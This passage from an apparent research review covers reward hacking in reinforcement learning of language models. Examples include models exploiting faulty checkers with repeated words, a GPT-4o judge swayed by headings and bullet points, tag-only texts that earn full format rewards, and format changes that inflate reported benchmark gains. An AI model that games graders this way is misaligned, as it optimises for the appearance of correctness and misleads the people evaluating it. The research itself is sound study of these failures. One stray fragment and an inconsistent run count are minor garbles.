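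In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions from memory, using a grader with errors they had added by hand. They compared the effect of these errors on new questions with the effect on the training questions. When the grader rewarded long wrong answers, 67% of the effect carried over to new questions, compared with about 1% when it rewarded wrong answers that a formula had picked without any visible pattern. Both kinds of error are systematic, because they depend on the text, but a model can generalize only from the one based on length.

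### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo kept writing in English but filled its responses with repeated words, which caused the language-detection program to misclassify them. Both runs followed the delay pattern, with a longer delay than for \[.

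When this fault was combined with the "Certainly" fault in a version where the English rule took priority, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped producing "Certainly" and was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely. Real checkers usually have several faults, so studying one at a time may miss what happens in practice.

False negatives cause only a delay if the model has another way to give the same answer. If it doesn't, it may get more reward for declining to answer, as in Yue and Vance's experiment. Their models earned 1 for an answer that the grader accepted, 0 for one that it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict model judge rejected 11 of these 12 answers, so they earned an average of about 1/12, compared with 0.5 for declining.

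After 120 steps, Llama declined to answer 98% of new questions about former capitals that it had previously got right, while still answering questions about present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had declined, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

To confirm the cause, they used a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama declined 5% of the new questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Such a loss barely shows in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know". This set-up is unusual because the model can decline to answer, but Egashira and colleagues also expect a plateau when a checker rejects every answer from one subject area, since no change of wording would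 help.

### Occasional use of a perfect checker

If a perfect checker is too expensive to use at every step, a developer could use it for some steps and a cheaper, faulty one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker on one step in every 10 was enough to make training mostly slow down instead of plateauing. The "python" run still collapsed on that schedule, though more slowly, and they had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent the collapse.

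The method restores accuracy, but in most cases the trigger remained. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 1. After that, the faulty checker gave every rollout the same reward, so the models improved at arithmetic only on the perfect checker's steps. On the one-in-10 schedule, that leaves at most 50 useful steps out of 500. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that test any defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

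### A judge misled by headings and bullet points

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes an unplanned case from a comparison of reward mixtures across four models and 16 runs. In some runs, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. At around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, started to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

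Su first checked whether the model's responses to 150 questions at the end of training contained the reference answer. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses as correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Of the responses marked correct, 85% did not contain it. Su does not explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%. Text matching can miss correct paraphrases, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the gap. The model's knowledge had hardly changed, so this looks more like a plateau in accuracy than a collapse.

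When Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, 95% to 97% of them got the same grade every time, so the judge's mistakes were not random. The responses had more headings, bullet points and bold text than those from the other runs, and included sections with titles such as "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

Su then asked GPT-4o to add this kind of structure to existing responses without changing their answers, and had the judge grade them again. Scores for the models that had not learned the trick rose by 7 to 13 points, or by 12 to 17 when a different model did the rewriting. The suspect model's score fell in three of four such tests, which Su takes as a sign that its layout already suited the judge. In the fourth, it rose by 10 points, so the layout can't have been quite ideal. Su doesn't report whether the rewritten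 responses still gave the same answers, and the rewriting model may have changed more than the layout.

GPT-4o does not seem to prefer such formatting in every setting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted and plain versions of the same content and found a strong preference for formatting in four model judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral. The weakness in Su's run may therefore have depended on the task or on the judge's instructions, which were long and full of examples and special rules. Model judges also have other weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi review several studies in which judges approved responses with no real answer.

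Su replaced the long instructions with five lines telling the judge to check only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer, and set the judge to give its most likely verdict instead of sampling one. The problem has not come back in many later runs, which is encouraging but hard to interpret because only one of the original 16 runs went wrong. If the risk were still one in 16, another 16 runs would all avoid the problem about 36% of the time.

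## Rewards for tags and answer format

In Su's run, the judge rewarded headings and bullet points by accident, but many training recipes reward layout on purpose. Most of them add a format reward, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, to the reward for a correct answer:

r = r_answer + w × r_format

The weight w sets how much the layout counts toward the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* weighted the two parts equally, while other recipes set w to 0.1 or less. With GRPO, even a weight this small is much riskier than it looks, because rewarding tidy output can still draw training away from solving the problem.

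### Four designs and the empty texts that satisfy them

The simplest design gives a fixed reward for following the whole format and nothing otherwise. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a response earns 0.1 if it puts its reasoning in think tags and its answer in answer tags, and 0 otherwise. Only a correctly formatted response can earn a further 1 for a correct answer, so a correct answer outside the tags earns less than a wrong answer in the right format.

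In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles using two graded format scores adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1 code. The first gives 0.25 for each of the four tags (opening and closing, for think and for answer) that appears exactly once. The second is the share of the response's characters taken up by a think block followed by an answer block, so 900 of 1,000 characters scores 0.9. Each score has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

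These two scores can differ for an ordinary response. The second allows at most one whitespace character between the blocks, so a response with a blank line there gets full marks for its tags but zero for coverage.

Ben Chaliah and Dellagi (2025), in *Datarus-R1*, reward tags for their position as well as their presence. Their model analyses data in steps, each with a thought and some code. The tag that opens a step earns 1 − (position / text length), which is 1 at the start of the text and close to 0 at the end. Five other tags earn fixed bonuses of between 0.2 and 0.8 wherever they appear.

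All of these scores ignore what the model writes between the tags, so each gives full marks to some worthless text:

| Design | Worthless text that scores full marks |
| --- | --- |
| All or nothing | A think block with no reasoning in it, then an answer block with any guess |
| 0.25 per tag | The four tags in any order, anywhere in a page of nonsense |
| Share of text covered | The four tags in the right order, with nothing between or around them |
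| Position and presence | A step tag at the very start, then the other rewarded tags in a row |

A model can also raise its position score by padding the end of its response, because the score divides the tag's position by the length of the text. A step tag after 100 characters of preamble scores 0.50 in a 200-character response and 0.95 in a 2,000-character one.

### Why a small weight is not small on hard questions

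Suppose that all eight rollouts for a question are wrong and that six of them follow the layout. Those six earn w and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75w, and the standard deviation is w × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433w. The advantages are:

well formed: (w − 0.75w) / 0.433w = +0.58

malformed: (0 − 0.75w) / 0.433w = −1.73

The weight w cancels out, for the same reason that rewards of 10 and 1 for a correct answer give the same advantages. A bonus of 0.05 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 1. (The tiny constant in the denominator matters only when w is also tiny.) The update from the hard question is based entirely on layout, yet it is about as strong as the update from a question that the model gets right half the time, which gives advantages of +1 and −1.

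Such questions can be common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. With the groups of 16 that Zhao and colleagues used, the figure is still 44%.

The same thing happens when all the answers are right, and graded scores make it worse. Suppose eight correct rollouts all have the right tags, but the tagged passage covers the whole text in six and 90% of it in the other two. With a weight of 0.05, the rewards differ by only 0.005, yet the advantages are again about +0.58 and −1.73. A graded score can go on rewarding trivial differences like this even after every rollout obeys the rule, when an all-or-nothing score would stop producing a signal.

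The weight starts to matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose one of the six well-formed rollouts is correct:

| Rollouts | Advantage with w = 0.1 | Advantage with w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 right, well formed | +2.63 | +1.88 |
| 5 wrong, well formed | −0.29 | +0.21 |
| 2 wrong, malformed | −0.58 | −1.46 |

When the format reward has the small weight, correctness determines most of the reward, and training discourages every wrong answer. Equal weights, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the five wrong answers in the right format a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely.

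Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. On the all-wrong question, the advantages are then +0.25w and −0.75w. With w = 0.1, they are +0.025 and −0.075, compared with ±0.5 on a question that the model gets right half the time. A small w now limits the effect of the format reward, although the model still learns only layout from the all-wrong question. A small w helps less if the model can solve almost none of the training questions, because it then shrinks nearly all the gradients equally. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales its updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so it largely cancels this reduction.

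Ben Chaliah and Dellagi instead reduce the weight during training. The weight follows a cosine curve from 1 at the start to 0.5 halfway through and 0 at the end, while a learned reward model that scores the quality of the analysis takes over. This can work because a learned model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score. With a checker that returns only 1 or 0, the schedule would have no effect on questions where every response is wrong until the weight was almost zero. They report that the step tag moved to the start of responses between about training steps 50 and 150, but they don't compare this with a run without the tag reward.

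### Training on format alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, removed the correct answer from the reward altogether. Their format reward is 1 if the response contains a box with a valid mathematical expression inside. Any text that ends in \boxed{1} passes. A second version adds a score for length:

up to the target: 1 − (1 − x/p)²

beyond the target: 1 − 2 × ((x − p) / (1 − p))²

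Here x is the response's length as a share of the maximum, and p is the target, normally 0.5. The score rises to 1 at the target, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A malformed response can't earn a positive reward, whatever its length. A response with a valid box and enough filler to reach half the maximum length would earn the full reward of 2.

Six models were trained with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, and the results were compared with those from training on true answers. The table shows the gain in points, averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

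| Model | True answers | Format only | Format and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +16.0 | +13.9 | +16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +16.4 | +15.0 | +20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | +8.3 | +6.4 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (further trained on mathematics) | +20.0 | +11.7 | +17.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | +9.3 | +4.1 | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +12.8 | +12.9 | +13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only run and the true-answer run improved together for about 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total gain. The format-only run then barely improved over the rest of its 100 steps. Other experiments also found that format rewards help, but by different amounts. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that an earlier study got about half the MATH-500 gain of true answers by rewarding this model only for using a box.

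Rewarding format and length can match rewarding true answers on some of the models, but the evidence that it does better is weak. When Xin and colleagues trained the 7B model on a second dataset, format and length averaged 55.7% and true answers 52.1%. The two runs tied on MATH-500, and the format-and-length run was slightly worse on AMC. Its whole lead came from AIME, where it solved 12 of 30 problems instead of 8. On the first dataset, a piecewise-linear version of the length score averaged 51.0%, slightly below format alone. Xin and colleagues also say that format and length reach over 90% of the final score of true answers on every model. Measured by gains from training, the figure is 78% for the 72B model and 85% for Llama.

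They also measured how many responses passed the format check, this time sampling responses to MATH-500 at random:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Well formed | Correct | Correct among well formed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| True answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The last column divides the second by the first, which assumes that a malformed response never counts as correct. On that assumption, the format reward mostly made more responses readable, while the reward based on true answers also made the readable responses correct more often. The comparison is rough because the responses that became readable may be to harder or easier questions than the rest.

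The gain from format-only training also depends on the decoding method. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points with random sampling and by 21.8 points, from 50.8% to 72.6%, with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token. The gain was probably larger with greedy decoding because the untrained model often repeated itself, including in long runs of boxes, and greedy decoding makes such loops hard to escape. Xin and colleagues found that this repetition had mostly stopped after 15 steps.

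A model's score before training can be misleading. Xin and colleagues measured DeepSeek-Math-7B at 1.0% on MATH-500 before training and 22.4% after training on true answers. But Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the untrained model at 19.4% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a study of ten base models. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent 21-point gain could come from the model learning to present answers it could already find.

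Xin and colleagues conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once, the same as after format-only training and almost the same as after training on true answers (94.4%). But scores this high leave little room for a difference. On AIME, training on true answers raised the figure from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

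### Models that already know the format

A format reward should help less if the model already follows instructions. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, using six instruction-tuned models and five benchmarks. Their method, RENT, uses no answer key and rewards the model for being confident in its next tokens. To find out whether RENT merely taught formatting, they also trained each model with a format-only reward. Except on GSM8K, they trained and tested on the same questions.

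The format-only reward raised the score in all 30 comparisons, but usually only slightly. On MATH-500, the average gain was 1.9 points and the largest was 3.9. The largest gain overall was on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 22.5% to 34.0%. Its starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the checker was probably failing to parse many of the original answers. RENT scored higher than the format-only reward in 25 of the 30 comparisons, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain its gains.

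Even the small gains may not all come from formatting. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards assigned by coin toss:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Coin toss | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |

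The two rewards gave almost identical results. If this model already used the required layout nearly every time, all the responses in most groups would have received the same format reward, and the improvement would need another explanation.

### When the format improves and the answers get worse

Rewarding format alone can also sharply reduce accuracy. A small run from 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for using answer tags. The share of responses with the right tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, but accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of that drop came in the first 20 steps.

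This was a single run of a very small model, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The reward was about as easy to satisfy as the one that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Egashira and colleagues used conditional advantage to explain the effects of "Certainly" and "python", and it may also explain why the two results differed. A format reward helps if well-formed responses tend to be better than the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's malformed responses probably included many that rambled or got stuck in a loop. The small model's tagged responses may more often have been quick guesses, though nobody measured this.

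### Strict rules and weaker models

Zeng and colleagues tested adding a strict format rule to a reward for correct answers. Their normal reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The strict version gave −1 to any response without the required layout, such as a boxed answer. With GRPO, this is the same as giving a format bonus with w = 1 and counting only well-formed answers as correct, because rewards of −1, 0 and 1 differ from 0, 1 and 2 only by a constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

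Under the strict rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the layout from the start, and its accuracy dropped only later in training, when its reasoning also became much shorter. With the normal reward, Llama's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%.

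Zeng and colleagues explain that the rule penalizes many correct attempts by models that can't yet follow it. In a bad case, four of eight rollouts on the ticket question might be right, but only one of those would have a box, while three of the four wrong ones would.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 right, boxed | 1 | +1.98 |
| 3 right, no box | −1 | −0.90 |
| 3 wrong, boxed | 0 | +0.54 |
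| 1 wrong, no box | −1 | −0.90 |

The four right answers receive −0.72 in total and the four wrong ones +0.72, so the net effect of training on this group is to discourage the model from multiplying. The example is deliberately unfavourable, and the totals would swap signs if only one of the wrong answers had a box. But a weak model could easily produce such groups, for instance if it includes the box more often when it guesses than when it works through a problem.

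Strict format rules do not always cause trouble. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, attribute their stable training partly to a stringent format reward that penalizes shortcuts. After training on only 5,000 logic puzzles, their 7B model also improved on AIME and AMC problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with their two small bonuses, its accuracy on one type of logic puzzle rose from 12.9% to 70.8%. Neither result isolates the effect of the format reward, but both show that a model can learn a lot despite one, at least if it can produce the layout fairly reliably. DeepSeek's much larger base model may have succeeded with equal weights for the same reason.

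### Requiring a format without paying for it

The best argument for a strict format is that the extractor doesn't have to guess where the answer is. Verma points out that a model can exploit a guessing extractor by producing text that merely looks like an answer. But a format can be required without a separate bonus, and Verma warns against adding one. A model that can't yet solve the problems can still earn the bonus, so the total reward climbs while accuracy stays near zero. Verma would reward the format only when the answer is also correct, which removes the reward signal from groups where every answer is wrong.

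Yan, Jiang and colleagues decided against a format reward in *InftyThink+* (2026), even though their system depends heavily on format. Their model reasons in rounds and ends each round with a summary that the software passes to the next. If the software can't find the summary, the attempt ends without a correct answer and gets no reward. Yan and colleagues argue that the reward for correct answers therefore already enforces the format, and that a format bonus could push the model towards "superficial template matching". They didn't test a version with the bonus. Relying on the task reward also only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise the reward gives no signal about format. To make sure it did, they first trained the model to imitate examples in the right format.

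Some evidence suggests that a format bonus can keep a model from dropping its tags. In a companion to the small GSM8K run, the reward depended only on the answer, which a tolerant extractor could find with or without tags. Tag use fell from 39.0% to 6.2%, while accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5%. When the reward gave a weight of 0.7 to the answer and 0.3 to the tags, tag use rose to 83.8% and accuracy to 32.5%. The second model is more useful if other software needs the tags. A stricter extractor might also have preserved them, because an untagged answer would then have earned nothing.

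Teaching the layout before reinforcement learning, as Verma and Yan and colleagues both do, avoids the problem of the cancelling weight but can lower the maximum accuracy the model reaches. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. It started with higher accuracy than the base model but reached a lower maximum, and the gap grew with more imitation training.

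The source of the examples may matter more than the training method. Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate existing worked solutions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 61.7% to 51.3%, while the share of well-formed responses barely changed. When they instead sampled responses from the model during training and had it imitate only the well-formed ones, accuracy rose to 71.3% and 95.0% of responses were well formed. These results are about as good as those from their format-only reinforcement learning, although they didn't test whether the resulting model would learn more from true answers.

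## Separating better answers from better-formatted answers

Training can teach a model to format its answers differently even without a format reward, and researchers often evaluate the trained model with an extractor much like the one used in training. Moving an answer from a sentence into a box can then raise measured accuracy without changing the answer. *Same Answer, New Box*, published in October 2026, measures this effect on models that other groups had trained and released.

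### Scoring the same outputs twice

The method needs no new training. It scores the same responses with two extractors. The public one looks for answers in particular places, while the fixed one recognises a stated answer in several forms.

reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with the public extractor

fixed-extractor gain = the same difference, with the fixed extractor

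format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

One question from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B picks option B, 5 m/s, in an ordinary sentence. After Zeng and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, the model ends its answer with the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the second. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from training is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed one. The 20.8-point difference is the format gain, and it makes up 68% of the larger figure, which is the format share.

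Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses and 7 of the trained model's, and marked them all wrong. In 43 of the base model's 56, the extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math code found the correct letter, usually because the model had copied out the whole option on its own line.

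| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on the same responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | Box, then several set phrases | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

If the third row is closest to the truth, the format share on this benchmark is about 97%.

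### The result for four 7B models

The main result covers ARC-Challenge and two broader knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. All three fall outside the mathematics that the models trained on, so researchers often take gains on them as a sign that reasoning skills transfer. The study compares four trained models from Zeng's group with their base models. Two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. Each model answered 500 questions per benchmark under two prompts, only one of which asked for a boxed letter, and four public extractors scored the responses.

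A format share means little when the reported gain is small, so the calculation includes only the 46 comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain and enough readable answers from both models. Each comparison covers one pair of models with one benchmark, prompt and extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so the format share is 82%. Adding the comparisons that have enough readable answers but small or negative gains lowers the share to 75%.

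After training, the models put their answers in a box more often. Among responses with a readable answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3% across all six pairs of base and trained models, and from 29.5% to 66.9% in the four main pairs. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models used a box in 96% to 97% of readable responses, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

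The fixed extractor could have favoured one side. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and reported which option each response chose, without being given the answer key or told which model wrote it. A third model settled disagreements. By this method, format accounted for 77% of the reported gain, with a 95% interval from 70% to 85%. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, the models' answers matched it 98.6% of the time. Two quite different methods therefore attribute most of the reported gain to format, though no person has read the responses.

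### Where the 82% does not apply

The share depends heavily on the extractor. It was 85% and 83% for the two that read only boxes, and 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Nearly all of the reported gain comes from extractors that look in a box first, and their repositories don't use them that way on these benchmarks. The prompt matters less. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't.

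The result also did not hold for the one larger pair with enough data, Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO. Its format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating these responses, the study had set a threshold of 40%, below which its main result would apply only to models of 7B and smaller. When asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its responses, compared with 42.2% for the base models in the main result, so training had little room to increase box use.

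Without that request, the near-zero format share seems partly coincidental. The box-only MATH extractor could read at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the trained model's, and it measured gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points from those few boxed answers. The fixed extractor could read most responses from both models and measured similar gains, 10.4 to 12.8 points, but from different answers. The 32B model does seem to have improved, but a near-zero format share doesn't mean that the box-only extractor measured the improvement properly.

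The 82% figure is not an estimate for any published score either. Zeng and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training, a gain of 18.6 points. On the study's own responses to the prompt that asks for a box, the same two models show a gain of 31.8 points with the box-only extractor, a gain of 3.8 with the fixed one and a loss of 12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Zeng and colleagues used a different prompt, random sampling and a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math code, so these figures can't show how much of their 18.6-point gain came from formatting. A format gain is at least possible in most published results of this kind, because 13 of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results that the study found in 18 recent model releases came from reading answers out of generated text.

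### A GSM8K score that starts at 11%

The split can be even more lopsided on the task used for training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 GRPO steps and asked them to write the final answer after four hash signs. Their strict extractor reads only the number after the hashes, while their lenient one falls back to the last number in the response if no number follows the hashes.

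| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Format gain | Gain with lenient extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +59.7 | +4.6 |
| The same, reworded request | 54.4% | 74.5% | +16.1 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +26.2 | +5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +15.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +14.1 | −0.2 |

About 93% of the small Qwen model's apparent, almost sevenfold improvement comes from better formatting. The model already scores 70.7% with the lenient extractor before training. Rewording the request raises the starting score by 43 points and removes most of the formatting gain, while the gain from better answers stays at about 4 points.

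Rewarding a familiar format has a similar effect. When Chang and colleagues asked for and rewarded boxes instead of hashes, the small Qwen model rose from 68.8% to 75.8% on its validation questions. With hashes, it rose from 7.1% to 76.1%. Reporting only the gain would make the run with hashes look ten times as effective, though the two models ended up about equally accurate.

A last-number extractor can pick up the wrong number, so the researchers also had people read 625 responses from three settings. Two annotators recorded each response's final answer without seeing the key, then judged whether it was correct. From these judgments, the estimated gain for the small Qwen model was 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted, but sampling uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. The strict gain exceeded the human-judged gain by at least 33.9 points. The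 annotations therefore confirm that format accounts for over half of the strict gain, but they can't confirm that the answers improved at all.

### When the trained format outlasts the request

Training a model to use one answer format can also make it less likely to follow later instructions to use another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to put its answer after hashes. Before training, 95.5% of its responses to this request had a number after the hashes. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the figure fell to 60.1%, 25.6%, 59.5% and 21.1% in four and rose to 98.0% in the fifth.

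This measure ignores whether the answer is right, and a response that uses both formats counts as following the request. Almost every response that failed the test used a box instead, including 1,038 of the 1,041 failures in the worst run. With two other wordings of the request, the same four runs got worse and the same one improved. An evaluation that asks for boxes would miss the problem. In the first run, accuracy was 92.3% when the prompt asked for boxes. With the hash request and a strict extractor, it fell from 77.7% before training to 56.4% after.

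The interference went only one way. Models trained to use hashes still used a box at least 99.5% of the time when asked. This is probably because Qwen already tended to use boxes, so the box reward strengthened an existing tendency while the hash reward added a new one. Chang and colleagues found no such interference when they trained OLMo-2 on JSON and XML, two common data formats that it already handled well.

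In a separate experiment, a smaller Qwen model was trained to imitate 7,377 worked solutions, in two versions that differed only in the final marker. Training on solutions ending in hashes reversed the model's preference for boxes in all three runs, while training on solutions ending in boxes left it almost unchanged. A model can therefore learn to prefer a marker from the marker alone.

The hash format caused a different problem on MATH-500. GSM8K answers are nearly always whole numbers, and the hash-trained model had learned to write a whole number after the hashes even when the answer wasn't one. On the 180 problems with other kinds of answers, such as fractions, negative numbers and formulas, the untrained model wrote the right answer after the hashes 87 times and the trained model did so 13 times. In one response, the trained model correctly derived and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after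 the hashes. In another, it boxed 6 + 9i, then wrote 69. On the 320 whole-number problems, correct answers after the hashes rose from 178 to 246 with training.

A model's overall score can rise because of better formatting even as its answers get worse. In two repeat runs, the strict score on MATH-500 rose by 11.0 and 15.8 points, while the Math-Verify score, based on the full responses, fell by 11.0 and 8.2 points. The gain from formatting can be larger than the total reported gain, which puts the format share above 100%.

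### Features that become stronger inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same split in a model's internal activity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the correct number in answer tags or a box. They analysed the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They fitted a single autoencoder to the base model and all later checkpoints so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout training.

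About ten features changed substantially, mostly in the layers near the output. Those that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

To test whether these features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the base model's activity while it was writing.

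| Model | Correct and in required format | Correct in any format | Uses required format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training without changing any weights. By these scores, they recover slightly more than the full gain from training, though the paper's abstract reports around 80%. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and the differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

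Longer training improved the answers as well as the format. After a further 2,000 steps, accuracy counting answers in any format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model, while use of the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. The strict score rose by 35.8 points, of which 10.8 came from better answers and 25.0 from better formatting.

Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of format features changed it by less than a percentage point. Adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. Improving arithmetic by adding features seems harder than improving formatting that way. Training strengthened similar format features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but removing features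 gave clear results only in the smallest model.

### Baselines that are too low

A gain can also look too large when researchers test the base model under poor conditions. In an essay from May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base model scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with scores for the same models from official releases and standardized evaluations. In most of the papers the base model's score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly evaluated base model. They attribute the low scores to answer formats and parsing, along with sampling temperature, limits on response length and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

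One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 from true rewards, 21.4 from random rewards and 16.4 from a format reward. The paper measured the untrained model at about 49%, while Zeng and colleagues measured it at 63.6%. Against the higher baseline, the model trained on the format reward hardly improved, reaching roughly 65%, and the gain from true rewards was only about 14 points.

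That subtraction is an unfair test, though, because it takes the trained model's score from one evaluation and the base model's from another, and better settings might have raised both. Some of the official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a model with improved reasoning should at least beat a base model that has seen a few examples, since examples are easy to add. They ask researchers to release trained models and individual responses so that others can score both models in the same way.

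Du and colleagues report a comparison of this kind:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, a few examples improve the base model almost as much as training does. On MATH-500, they provide only about a third of the gain from training, and training adds another 16 points. The essay's criticism therefore fits the GSM8K result much better than the MATH-500 result.

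Another of the seven papers trained a model on a single example. Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that gains can go beyond format correction, while *Same Answer, New Box* cites the same paper's finding that a format reward alone recovers most of the gain. The two readings can both be correct, but the improvement that formatting doesn't explain is much smaller than the headline result.

### Answers the model never stated

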